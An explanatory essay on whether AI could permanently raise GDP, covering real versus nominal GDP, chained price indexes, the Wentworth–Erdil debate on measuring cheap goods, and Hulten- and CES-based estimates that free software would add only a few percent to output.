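# Would AI raise GDP permanently? Growth, falling prices and the measurement of abundance

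## What GDP counts and what a permanent rise would mean

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Governments, investors and economists use it, adjusted for inflation, as the standard measure of an economy's size and growth. Artificial intelligence makes GDP harder to interpret because it may make things that people now pay for almost free. Suppose AI let any firm or household have whatever software it wanted for free. It is not obvious whether GDP would soar, barely move or fall. People who have thought hard about AI have given all three answers, though usually about AI as a whole rather than software alone.

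Those who expect GDP to soar often work in the AI industry. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list some of their predictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested growth of something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* has 30 percent and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100 percent a year. (Moll and Imas themselves think 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.)

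The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the case for a small effect. Software spending is only about 2 percent of the US economy, according to Timothy Taylor's summary of Jones's argument, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), and free software would not make land or natural resources less scarce.

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, said in an interview that labor makes up $15 trillion of US GDP and that most of this will disappear once AI does the work for free (Shontell 2026, *Famed investor Vinod Khosla predicts free AI labor*). He does not think this will make people poorer. He suspects that by 2040 an income of $30,000, or maybe even $10,000, will buy much more than $100,000 buys today.

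The fall in GDP that Khosla describes and the boom that Amodei describes could happen in the same economy in the same year, because Khosla is referring to the dollar value of output and Amodei to the quantity produced. The national accounts report these separately, as nominal and real GDP.

### How the accounts work

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figures, describes more than one way to calculate GDP in its definition of *Gross domestic product*. One is to add up the value of final goods and services. Another is to add up each producer's value added, which is its sales minus its purchases of inputs from other producers. If a software company sells $100 million of programs a year and pays other firms $30 million for cloud computing and supplies, its value added is $70 million. Without the subtraction, the accounts would count the cloud computing twice,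 once when the cloud firm sells it and again in the price of the software.

Nominal GDP values output at that period's prices, so it rises when people produce more and also when prices rise. Real GDP removes the price changes, so it tracks quantities. Cold Takes' *What is Economic Growth?* gives the example of an island that produces 10,000 servings of rice and 10,000 of beans at $10 each, for a nominal GDP of $200,000. The next year it has more farmers, who produce 12,000 servings of each, and the price has risen to $15. Nominal GDP is now $360,000, which is 1.8 times what it was, while prices are 1.5 times what they were. Dividing 1.8 by 1.5 gives 1.2, so real GDP has grown 20 percent, the same as food production.

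The island is easy because both prices move together. Real prices do not, and statisticians therefore need a price index, an average of price changes that gives more weight to the things people spend more on. If rent takes three quarters of spending and rises 4 percent, while food takes the other quarter and its price stays put, the index rises 3 percent. (BEA links such comparisons, year by year, into what it calls a chained index.)

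In the latest American figures, nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in the third quarter and real GDP at 4.3 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Rising prices account for the difference of a little under 2 percentage points. BEA also reports a different price index, which rose 2.7 percent in the same quarter. It covers what Americans buy, including imports, but excludes what they export.

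Khosla's forecast looks less strange under these definitions. If a typical income fell from $100,000 to $30,000 while prices fell by 80 percent, nominal income would fall by 70 percent, but real income would rise by 50 percent.

Imas concludes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that real GDP could fall too, but that this is improbable. It would take a near-total collapse of labor's share of income, rich people who want nothing new, and governments that do nothing. Imas illustrates the possibility with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners of capital live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing and harvesting and could produce 10,000 units, but the workers now earn nothing, and each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts. Demand is only 200 units, so the machines mostly stand idle and output shrinks.

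Three more terms come up constantly in arguments about AI and growth. A good's spending share is the fraction of total spending that goes to it, and it determines how much the good's growth counts. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the rule for consumer goods as a weighted average:

growth of real consumption = (share of good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share of good 2 × growth of good 2) + …

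where the growth of a good means growth in its quantity. If a good takes 20 percent of spending, a 1 percent increase in its quantity adds 0.2 percent to the total.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined labor and capital used to produce it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates it by dividing an index of real output by an index of those inputs. BLS's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that output of private businesses outside farming grew 2.6 percent, combined inputs grew 1.7 percent, and TFP grew 0.8 percent after rounding. The research organization RAND points out that TFP does not rise just because firms invest in more machinery. They have to get more output from the same labor and capital. New AI chips add to capital, but they raise TFP only if output grows by more than the extra inputs account for.

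The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers or producers switch toward whatever becomes cheaper. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Cars and tires are complements, with an elasticity well below one, because drivers would still want only four tires and a spare for each car even if tires were free. Butter and margarine are substitutes, with an elasticity above one for most cooks, and if either became cheap enough, many of them would switch to it. If the price of one good halves relative to another, people buy about 41 percent more of it relative to the other good when the elasticity is 0.5, and four times as much when it is 2.

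The same idea applies to the tasks that go into making something. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution below one between tasks, and in its model total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. Growth economists call the tasks that stay scarce weak links. For example, a builder who gets architectural drawings instantly and for free still has to wait for the concrete to set.

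### A temporary boost, a level effect and a growth effect

People who say AI will raise GDP may mean any of three things. A temporary boost disappears when its cause ends. A level effect is a lasting rise in GDP, but growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate.

The numerical examples of these cases start with GDP at 100 and growth of 2 percent a year, and the sizes of the effects are only illustrative. Average US income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Conversable Economist reports from Jones's work, though total GDP has grown faster because the population has grown too. In the temporary case, an investment boom lifts GDP 3 percent above its old path by year 5, then fades out by year 10. In the level case, AI raises GDP by 10 percent, spread evenly over ten years, and then has no further effect. In the growth case,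 annual growth rises from 2 to 3 percent and stays there.

| | Today | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI effect | 100 | 110.4 | 121.9 | 148.6 |
| Temporary boost | 100 | 113.7 | 121.9 | 148.6 |
| Level effect | 100 | 115.8 | 134.1 | 163.5 |
| Growth effect | 100 | 115.9 | 134.4 | 180.6 |

In the temporary case, GDP grows about 2.6 percent a year for five years and then about 1.4 percent a year for the next five. It has to grow more slowly than normal to return to its old path, so a temporary boost ends with a period that feels like a slump even if nothing has gone wrong.

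Building a data center adds to GDP during construction, whatever the center later earns. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the jump from a first estimate of 3.4 percent to consumer spending and stronger business investment, fueled by the AI buildout and by software. Investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If firms spent the same amount every year, the spending would sustain the level of GDP but add nothing to its growth. Whether the buildout has a permanent effect on GDP depends on what people do with the data centers afterwards.

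The level and growth paths are harder to tell apart, because GDP alone would not distinguish them after ten years. Both grow at about 3 percent a year over that decade, and at the end of it they differ by about 0.2 percent. Growth on the level path then drops back to 2 percent, and the gap widens to 17 points by year 20. By year 40, GDP is about 243 on the level path and 326 on the growth path. A decade of fast growth is therefore weak evidence for a growth effect, unless there is also some reason to think its cause will persist.

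A rise in the level of GDP can be permanent, and so can a rise in its growth rate. An economy that stays 10 percent larger than it would have been produces more every year, even if its growth rate is the same as before. AI could therefore raise GDP permanently without permanently making the economy grow faster.

Published estimates often leave this open. In one of Anthropic's economic scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, and in another it is 8.3 percent higher. These figures alone are compatible with all three paths, since a gap in 2030 might later close, stay the same or widen.

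Permanence is also separate from size. If an economy grew tenfold in 15 years and then returned to 2 percent growth forever, the expansion would be a level effect, even though it would be the largest economic event in history. A permanent rise in growth from 2.0 to 2.1 percent would be a growth effect, but after 20 years the economy would be only about 2 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

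### From levels to rates and back

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels first: ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate that this requires. If GDP is to multiply by a factor F in T years, the yearly growth rate must be

g = F^(1/T) − 1.

For GDP to double in 15 years, it must grow about 4.7 percent a year (2^(1/15) − 1). To rise tenfold in the same time, it must grow about 16.6 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, GDP grows about 35 percent in 15 years and takes 35 years to double.

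The growth rates in the AI industry's forecasts would make the economy many times larger if they lasted. Growth of 5 percent a year would about double the economy in 15 years, while 15 percent would make it about eight times as large, so the gap between the two rates is much bigger than it may sound. Over the same period, 10 percent would make the economy about four times as large and 30 percent 51 times. Doubling every year would multiply it by nearly 33,000. Over 30 years, each of these factors would be squared. Even 4.7 percent a year would then make the economy four times as large, and 16.6 percent would make it a hundred times as large. Moll and Imas say that nothing in standard growth theory rules out such rates.

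Doubling the economy within 15 years requires faster growth if the acceleration is delayed. If growth stays at 2 percent a year for the first five years, it must average about 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten.

### Three claims about cheap goods

People who doubt that AI's benefits will show up in GDP tend to make one of three claims, and often switch between them. The example of free software that does a household's taxes can show how the claims differ.

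Cheap goods add little to GDP, even if statisticians record everything correctly, because real GDP growth weights each good by its share of spending. Once households no longer pay for tax preparation, for example, it has almost no share of spending, so further improvements to it add almost nothing to real growth.

GDP data mismeasure cheap goods when statisticians miss a fall in price, an improvement in quality, or the product altogether. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, note that the GDP accounts do not consistently record a product when its price does not reflect the cost of producing it. The gap may be large for AI itself. Korinek and McKelvey, in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that US production of AI, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and call this growth largely invisible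 in conventional statistics. Taylor's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports their estimate that actual spending on AI computing was only about $250 billion a year, and adds that twenty times as much AI need not be worth twenty times as much to its users.

GDP would be the wrong measure of prosperity even if the data were perfect. Trammell calls problems like free products and unpaid housework "mere measurement issues" that could in principle be fixed. The "deep issue", for Trammell, is that people's tastes differ and change as people get richer. As a result, if we compare different paths that technology might take, the path with higher real GDP need not be the one that leaves society better off.

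Better price data would help with mismeasurement but not with the other two. The claims are also hard to test separately. A small effect of AI on the published figures would support the view that cheap goods add little to GDP only to the extent that statisticians have measured those goods properly.

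## How real GDP treats a good whose price collapses

When one good becomes much cheaper than the rest, real growth depends on which year's prices statisticians use to value output. Growth measured at the prices from before the fall can differ by a factor of ten from growth measured at the prices from after it. The choice of year makes no difference when all prices move together, as on the island of rice and beans.

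Suppose an economy produces software and everything else. In year 0 people buy 2 units of software and 98 units of everything else, all at a price of 1. Software is therefore 2 percent of spending, about the same share as in the United States. By year 1 the price of software has dropped by 95 percent.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 units at 1.00 = 2 | 20 units at 0.05 = 1 |
| Everything else | 98 units at 1.00 = 98 | 99 units at 1.00 = 99 |
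| Nominal GDP | 100 | 100 |

People now have ten times as much software and slightly more of everything else, but total spending is 100 in both years, so nominal GDP does not grow.

### Old prices, new prices and the Fisher average

A Laspeyres index uses the old prices for both years. If p stands for prices, q for quantities and Σ for the sum over all goods, it is

Laspeyres = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀ = (20 + 99) / (2 + 98) = 1.19

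and real GDP grows 19 percent. A Paasche index uses the new prices for both years:

Paasche = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀ = (1 + 99) / (0.1 + 98) = 1.019

Now real GDP grows only 1.9 percent. The difference comes entirely from the 18 extra units of software, which are worth 18 at the old price, nearly a fifth of the economy, but 0.9 at the new price. The extra unit of everything else adds 1 in either case.

Both figures are arithmetically correct but extreme. Hardly anyone would have bought the twentieth unit of software at a price of 1, so the Laspeyres index overstates what the extra units were worth to buyers. The Paasche index understates that value because it counts the third unit at 0.05, though someone would have bought it at a price only a little below 1.

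A Fisher index, named after the American economist Irving Fisher, is the geometric mean of the two:

Fisher = √(1.19 × 1.019) = 1.101

This gives growth of 10.1 percent, as if each extra unit of software were worth about 0.50, roughly halfway between the old price and the new one. There is no particular reason to think the average extra unit was worth that much.

### The same price fall in small steps

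Chaining means measuring growth over short periods, each with its own prices, and multiplying the results together. Suppose the economy starts and ends at the same points as before, but gets there gradually, with each price and quantity changing by a constant percentage at every step. Total growth, in percent, then depends on the number of steps:

| Steps | Laspeyres, chained | Paasche, chained | Fisher, chained |
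|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 1.9 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

With enough steps, all three indexes settle at about 4.4 percent, because old and new prices hardly differ within a step. Each new unit of software counts at close to the price people paid when they first bought it. Most of the extra units are bought late, when software is already cheap, and the price is down to about 0.11 by the time half of them have been bought. Valued this way, the 18 extra units are worth about 3.3, compared with about 9 in the single-step Fisher index. The extra unit of everything else brings the total to a little over 4.

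The rule that a good contributes its spending share times its growth works only for small changes like these. Applied to the whole jump, it would multiply software's 2 percent share by its 900 percent growth, so software would contribute 18 points of growth, as it does in the Laspeyres index. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan 2000) describes a shortcut, the Törnqvist index, which averages each good's share at the start and end of the period and multiplies it by the good's growth in logarithms. It gives about 4.6 percent here, very near the chained answer.

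Official statisticians have to measure growth in discrete steps, so a sudden price collapse can add more to measured GDP than a gradual one that ends at the same prices and quantities. According to BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), the agency computes a Fisher index for each pair of adjacent years and multiplies these together. It also computes quarterly indexes, but adjusts them to agree with the annual ones. If the whole collapse in software prices happened between one year and the next, BEA's formula would give growth of 10.1 percent. If it took twelve years, the formula would give 4.4 percent in total, or less than 0.4 percent a year.

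### Why BEA gave up fixed prices in 1996

From about the Second World War until 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Computers made this hard to sustain. Steindel (1995) reports in *Chain-weighting*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York article, that the price index for computers and office machinery fell an average of 11 percent a year from 1985 to 1995, while real spending on them grew nearly 21 percent a year. The base year at the time was 1987, so BEA was valuing the fastest-growing product in the economy at a price years out of date.

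To show why this is a problem, Steindel imagines a factory that makes widgets. In 1987 a computer costs more than a widget, but by 1995 they sell for the same price and take the same materials and labor to make. The owner then turns a knob and the factory makes computers instead. Nobody is better off, yet real GDP in 1987 prices goes up, because the BEA counts each computer at its 1987 price, which was higher than a widget's.

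Every few years, BEA moved the base year forward to bring the prices up to date. But each move also changed the growth rates for every earlier year. The shift from 1982 to 1987 prices cut average growth for 1982–88 by 0.3 percentage points, according to Steindel. Freezing the base year would have avoided these revisions, but the prices would have become increasingly outdated.

Whelan's calculations for 1998 show how outdated base-year prices could become. With the same output in each calculation, US real GDP grew 4.5 percent that year at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices.

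Measuring real GDP at the prices of a fixed base year causes what economists call substitution bias. People buy more of what becomes relatively cheap, so quantities tend to grow fastest for the goods whose prices fall. Base-year prices give those goods too much weight in later years and too little in earlier ones, so they tend to overstate growth after the base year and understate growth before it.

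The problem also affects goods other than computers. Landefeld and Parker (1997), in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, point out that the old method exaggerated the fall in GDP after the Second World War because it valued the lost output of military equipment at the prices of a much later year, when such equipment was relatively more expensive.

Chaining solved most of this problem. BEA uses 1987 prices only to measure growth into and out of 1987, so later price changes no longer alter recorded growth, though BEA still revises old figures when it gets better data. Some critics objected in 1995 that the new method would reduce reported growth just as high technology was transforming the economy. Steindel answered that simply moving the base year to 1992 would also have reduced it, and that continuing to use 1987 prices to get higher growth rates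 was hard to defend.

Under the new method, the real components of GDP no longer add up to real GDP. In the software example, year-1 output at year-0 prices is 20 for software plus 99 for everything else, or 119. Chained real GDP is 110.1 if BEA makes one comparison and about 104.4 if it makes many. Subtracting real software from real GDP therefore doesn't give the real growth of the rest of the economy.

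Whelan shows that subtracting real computer output from real GDP can greatly exaggerate how much computers contributed to growth. US real GDP grew 3.8 percent a year over 1996–98, but only 2.1 percent with real computer output subtracted. This makes computers look like the dominant cause of the boom because the subtraction weights them at 1992 prices, when they cost far more. BEA advises measuring a sector's importance by its share of nominal spending, and the same advice applies to anyone comparing "real AI output" with real GDP.

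### Wentworth's argument about the goods "revolutionized least"

The AI researcher John Wentworth drew a much more pessimistic conclusion about real GDP in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021). US real GDP had grown only about sixfold since 1960, but an ordinary desk now held a laptop, a smartphone and an internet connection. He guessed that the equivalent of any one of these would have cost at least a hundred times an average annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all. He therefore asked why GDP hadn't grown by a factor of hundreds.

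Wentworth's explanation is that statisticians calculate real GDP at recent prices. In his example, people start with 3 units each of apples and brass, at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to $0.10 and people use 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. At the old prices, GDP triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, or 36 percent.

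The effect is much larger over longer periods. Wentworth assumes, as a rough and deliberately conservative figure, that transistors have become a trillion times cheaper since 1960. The transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars at 1960 prices. At recent prices, all the transistors in the world in 1960 were worth almost nothing, and the growth in their number since then hardly affects GDP. Goods that are still expensive, such as housing, dominate the series, so Wentworth concludes that real GDP mainly measures the goods that are "revolutionized least".

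Wentworth applies this to the argument that AI progress will probably be smooth because GDP has grown smoothly through many technological upheavals. He used to consider that smooth growth fairly strong evidence, but now thinks we can learn "basically-nothing" about AI from it. He argues that after a huge jump in AI capabilities, statisticians would recalculate GDP at post-jump prices. Something that was still hard to produce (he suggests paintings by the old masters) would dominate the new figures, so the curve would still look smooth.

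Wentworth does think slow GDP growth is informative about how widely progress is spread across industries. A century or two ago, nearly every major industry was improving rapidly, but recent progress has been concentrated in information technology. A measure that gives little weight to the fastest-improving goods would therefore show faster growth in the earlier period, which he thinks is a fair description of what happened.

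### Chaining removes the hindsight

Wentworth noted in a disclaimer that BEA has used chaining since 1996, and said the conclusion was "basically similar" under either method. A commenter, Bethel, replied that chaining deserved more than a disclaimer. BEA introduced it partly to deal with the problem Wentworth describes, and nearly all OECD countries have adopted it. Canada switched in 1997, Australia in 1998 and the United Kingdom in 2003.

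Bethel's point is a more serious objection than it may seem. The sixfold growth in Wentworth's puzzle comes from BEA's chained series, in which BEA measured the growth in computing during the 1970s with 1970s prices. The later collapse in those prices did not change the result, so hindsight cannot be the reason the sixfold figure is so low.

The choice of method matters a great deal in Wentworth's example. A Fisher index gives growth of 102 percent for the apples and brass. If the change happens gradually and BEA chains it in small steps, growth is about 95 percent. Either way, GDP roughly doubles, even though output of the least revolutionized good has not changed.

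It also matters for a claim by another commenter, who compared the brass breakthrough with a case where apples and brass both halve in price and people buy 50 percent more of each. Measured at the new prices, the broad but modest progress produces more growth, 50 percent against 36. Chaining reverses the ranking, because it puts growth from the brass breakthrough at 95 percent. Progress in one sector can produce a lot of growth if that sector starts out as half of the economy. Computing never accounted for anything like half of American spending, and its small share at the time explains Wentworth's puzzle better than its low price afterwards.

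### When a low weight is the right weight

The commenter maximkazhenkov argued that cheap goods should have a low weight. In 1960 a typical transistor helped to plan trajectories for moon missions or run a banking system. By 2021 it more likely helped someone watch TikTok. A millionfold increase in transistors did not bring a million times the benefit, and people with better phones still needed housing.

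Wentworth agreed that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last, but saw no single correct price for valuing them. The first thousand iPhones could have sold for far more than the billionth, so valuing every phone at the current price understates their total contribution.

Chaining largely avoids this difficulty because it does not have to value every unit at the same price. It counts the early units at high prices and the later ones at low prices, as in the 18 units of software worth 3.3. With continuous measurement, this amounts to moving down the demand curve, which shows how much people would buy at each price, and adding up what each extra unit is worth to its buyer.

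It can't do this if the early steps never happen. Maximkazhenkov gives the example of a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If the pill is very expensive at first and gradually gets cheaper, GDP rises a lot as sales spread. If it is sold at a trivial price from the start, it adds almost nothing, and GDP might even shrink because much of the health care industry would collapse. Statisticians would have no earlier market price to use. Products that are free from the start are an extreme case and raise further problems. Maximkazhenkov concluded that GDP measures economic activity more than value, and Wentworth added the remark to his post.

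### The case where GDP tracks welfare exactly

The most mathematical reply came from Ege Erdil, who argued that real GDP is designed to work over short intervals and does so correctly. Let u be a person's utility, a number that is higher for combinations of goods the person prefers, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the quantities consumed. Utility changes over time at the rate

du/dt = Σ (∂u/∂cₖ) × (dcₖ/dt)

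The first term in the sum is the marginal utility of good k, or how much one more unit would add. People who spend their money sensibly buy goods until the ratio of marginal utilities equals the ratio of prices. Dividing both sides by the marginal utility of good 1 therefore gives

(du/dt) / (∂u/∂c₁) = Σ pₖ × (dcₖ/dt)

where pₖ is the price of good k in units of good 1. The right side is the change in real output at current prices. The left side is how fast the person is becoming better off, also in units of good 1. Over a short interval they are equal, and a good that has become cheap gets a low weight because one more unit of it adds little to utility.

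Over long periods Erdil's result needs an assumption about preferences. One that works is Cobb-Douglas preferences, under which people spend a fixed fraction of their budget on each good whatever the prices. (The software example breaks this assumption, since the share of software falls from 2 to 1 percent.) If software always takes 2 percent of the budget, utility can be written as

u = software^0.02 × everything else^0.98

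If software becomes a trillion times more plentiful and a trillion times cheaper while everything else stays the same, GDP is 20 billion times larger at the old prices and 2 percent larger at the new prices. Chaining in small steps gives a 74 percent increase, as does the utility formula, since a trillion to the power of 0.02 is 1.74. The change in software alone makes people as well off as they would be with 74 percent more of everything.

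The small steps are essential. A Fisher index that compared the first year directly with the last would make GDP about 143,000 times larger.

Trammell shows that the result holds whenever everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that people divide their budgets in the same proportions however rich they are. Real people's preferences differ and aren't homothetic, which can make real GDP depend on the order in which technologies arrive. Erdil also acknowledges that, even in the ideal case, prices show which combinations of goods people prefer but not by how much, so real GDP can't measure how much life has improved since 1960 without further assumptions.

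Wentworth accepted most of the mathematics but still thought GDP at 1960 prices was the best guide to how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Erdil objected that wine made in 2058 is impossible to produce today at any cost and will be easy to produce in 2058, yet nobody thinks this will make 2058 a strange year. Wentworth replied that Erdil was confusing the cost of making something with its value to a buyer, since a pallet of 2058 wine would fetch only a finite price at auction today. This reply is fair, but it also weakens Wentworth's opening puzzle, which relied on what a laptop would have cost in 1960.

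### What is left of the argument

In the exchange with Erdil, Wentworth restated his claim more modestly, saying that the GDP curve looks almost the same with or without an electronics revolution, at least if prices fall by more than consumption rises. Both two-good examples meet that condition. In the software economy, growth is 1.0 percent without the extra software and about 4.4 percent with it. Spread over ten years, the difference is about a third of a percentage point a year, which would be easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. In the brass economy, the difference would be obvious, because growth is zero without the breakthrough and about 95 percent with it.

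So Wentworth is right about technologies that start with a small share of spending. A tenfold or even a millionfold improvement in one of them may barely raise real GDP, and if its share shrinks as it gets cheaper, each further improvement will add less than the last. But growth in chained GDP mostly reflects the goods people spend the most on at the time, whether or not those goods are improving quickly, so it is wrong to say that GDP tracks the goods "revolutionized least".

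His inference about AI is partly right. Smooth GDP growth in the past is poor evidence that any particular technology advanced smoothly, because computing advanced spectacularly with little visible effect on GDP growth. It is better evidence that no technology has suddenly multiplied the output of a large part of what people buy. If AI did that within a year or two, chained GDP would jump, and later price changes would not erase the jump. GDP growth might still look ordinary after a sudden leap in AI capabilities if the things AI made abundant were only a few percent of spending, or if firms were slow to use it.

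## Why free software might add only about two percent

For a small improvement in one sector, economists can work out the effect on the whole economy with a single multiplication. The American economist Charles Hulten proved in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978) that a small gain in a sector's productivity raises total output by the gain times the sector's sales divided by GDP. That ratio is the sector's Domar weight, after the economist Evsey Domar. If several sectors improve at once, the effects add up:

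growth of total output = (Domar weight of sector 1 × productivity growth in sector 1) + (Domar weight of sector 2 × productivity growth in sector 2) + …

with the economy's total labor and capital held constant. If software sales equal 3 percent of GDP and software makers become 10 percent more productive, GDP rises by about 0.3 percent.

The calculation uses sales, even though GDP counts only value added, because a productivity gain raises a company's whole output. The software company, for example, sells $100 million of programs and buys $30 million of cloud computing and supplies. If it gets 1 percent more out of the same staff, machines and purchases, it has $1 million more software to sell. Applying the 1 percent to its $70 million of value added would give only $700,000.

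Domar weights usually add up to more than one, because sales count some output more than once. Suppose an economy consists of farmers who sell $40 of wheat to bakers, and bakers who sell $100 of bread. GDP is $100, and the weights are 0.4 for farming and 1 for baking. If both sectors become 1 percent more productive, GDP rises 1.4 percent. The bakers get 1 percent more bread from the same inputs, and the farmers' improvement adds another 0.4 percent.

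Hulten's theorem assumes competitive markets in which workers and machines are already employed where they add the most value. The last worker in software then adds about as much value as the last worker in baking, so if a small productivity gain leads a few people to move from one to the other, total output barely changes as a result of the move.

### Large changes

Productivity in software could rise a thousandfold or a millionfold. If software's weight in GDP stayed the same, the effect on GDP would grow without limit as productivity rose.

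But a sector's weight changes as its price changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, 2019) extends Hulten's theorem to large changes, where this matters. When a sector's output is a complement to everything else, its share of spending falls as it gets cheaper, so each further improvement adds less to GDP. If the sector becomes less productive, its share rises and each further loss reduces GDP by more. Hulten's multiplication therefore overstates the benefit of a large improvement and understates the damage from a large failure.

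Charles Jones applied this reasoning to software in a talk in May 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026). He asked what would happen if the United States had infinite software today, and answered that it would be "just 2% richer", because software is about 2 percent of GDP. (Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of his journal article on the subject. The note adds that Anthropic contacted him only after he had finished the paper.)

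### Deriving the two percent

The result comes from a production function that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks in general. With only two inputs, software (S) and everything else (R), total output Y satisfies

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × S^((σ−1)/σ) + b × R^((σ−1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and a and b are constants. The formula is much easier to read when σ is 0.5, because the exponents are then all −1:

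1/Y = a/S + b/R

If we choose units so that S, R and Y all start at 1, then a is software's share of output, 0.02, and b is 0.98. If the amount of software then grows without limit while everything else stays the same, a/S shrinks to zero, which leaves 1/Y = 0.98. Output is therefore 1/0.98 = 1.0204, a gain of about 2 percent.

The same steps work for any σ below one. The exponent on S is negative, so the software term vanishes as S grows, and output rises by the factor

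(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

where s is software's initial share. When s is small, the gain is approximately s × σ/(1−σ).

The result depends surprisingly little on the increase in software being infinite. The table compares the percentage gain in output at σ = 0.5 with the gain if software kept a fixed weight of 2 percent, as under the Cobb-Douglas preferences in the previous section.

| Amount of software multiplied by | Fixed 2 percent weight | σ = 0.5 |
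|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8 | 2.0 |

For a 10 percent increase in software, the two methods nearly agree, as Hulten's theorem implies. At σ = 0.5, doubling the amount of software produces half of the total gain, and having ten times as much produces nine tenths of it. Going from ten times to a million times as much adds about 0.2 percent.

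Software can be indispensable even if having more of it adds little to output. Banks, hospitals and airlines would stop working without it, and the formula behind the 2 percent figure is consistent with this. Under that formula, output would fall 7 percent if the economy lost 80 percent of its software, and by about two thirds if it lost 99 percent.

The answer depends heavily on σ, though. With infinite software, GDP rises by 0.7 percent if σ is 0.25, by 2 percent if it is 0.5, and by 6 percent if it is 0.75. The gain has no upper limit once σ reaches one. Jones's simple rule, that an infinite amount of something raises GDP by its share of GDP, is thus the special case of σ = 0.5. (In the software economy of the previous section, tenfold more software added about 3.4 percent, nearly twice as much as in the table. The prices and quantities in that example imply a σ of about 0.77.)

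Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which would cut the gain from infinite software to 0.9 percent. They take this value from research on how easily firms substitute between capital and labor. One review of the literature puts that elasticity at about 0.3, and some recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper bounds for σ, because firms also hand over more tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are. These estimates are reasonable evidence that production in general has weak links, but they are less direct evidence about software, since none of them measures how readily firms and households would use more software in place of other things.

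### What the programmers do next

So far the calculation has left everything else unchanged. But software takes people, offices and computers to make. If software became free, these could be used to make other things, and output would rise further.

Suppose software uses the same mix of labor and capital as the rest of the economy. Its share s of total costs then pays for a fraction s of all the labor and capital, and the other tasks use the remaining 1 − s. Once software needs no inputs, the other tasks can have all of them, which is 1/(1−s) times as much as before. Multiplying the earlier factor by this one gives

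(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) × (1 − s)^(−1) = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, output rises by these percentages:

| Share of the economy that becomes free | Other inputs fixed | Freed inputs move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2 | 4 |
| 10 percent | 11 | 23 |
| 50 percent | 100 | 300 |

Moving the people and equipment that used to make the free good into other work helps even when σ is close to zero, where extra units of the free good are worthless without more of everything else. A builder who gets free drawings still has to wait for the concrete, but the architects who no longer have to make the drawings can help pour it. In that extreme case, the gain from 2 percent of the economy becoming free is again about 2 percent, all of it from the people and equipment that moved.

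For software, the higher figures seem a better guide to the long run. Economies regularly move 2 percent of their workers and capital from one use to another, although this may take several years and be unpleasant for the people who have to move. If the freed workers and capital go to other uses, infinite software would raise GDP by 4.1 percent at σ = 0.5, or 2.9 percent at Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3. "About two percent" is therefore a little low, but not by enough to change Jones's point.

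For half the economy, the distinction matters far more. A gain of 300 percent requires half of all labor and capital to be equally productive in the other half. But a software engineer may be a poor electrician, and a data center can't be used as a hospital. If little of that labor and capital can be reused this way, the gain is closer to 100 percent.

### Which share to use

The elasticity is hard to measure, but the result depends even more on what share of the economy is assumed to become free. Free software might mean that people no longer pay for the programs they now buy. It might also mean that AI does everything a person can do at a computer, which would make that share more than ten times as large.

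The narrowest choice is the software industry. Jones and Tonetti point out that publishing, the industry that includes software companies, accounted for less than 1.7 percent of US GDP in 2021. That is the natural figure for estimating what happens when existing programs become free. It is slightly too broad because it includes book and newspaper publishers, but it leaves out firms that write custom programs for clients.

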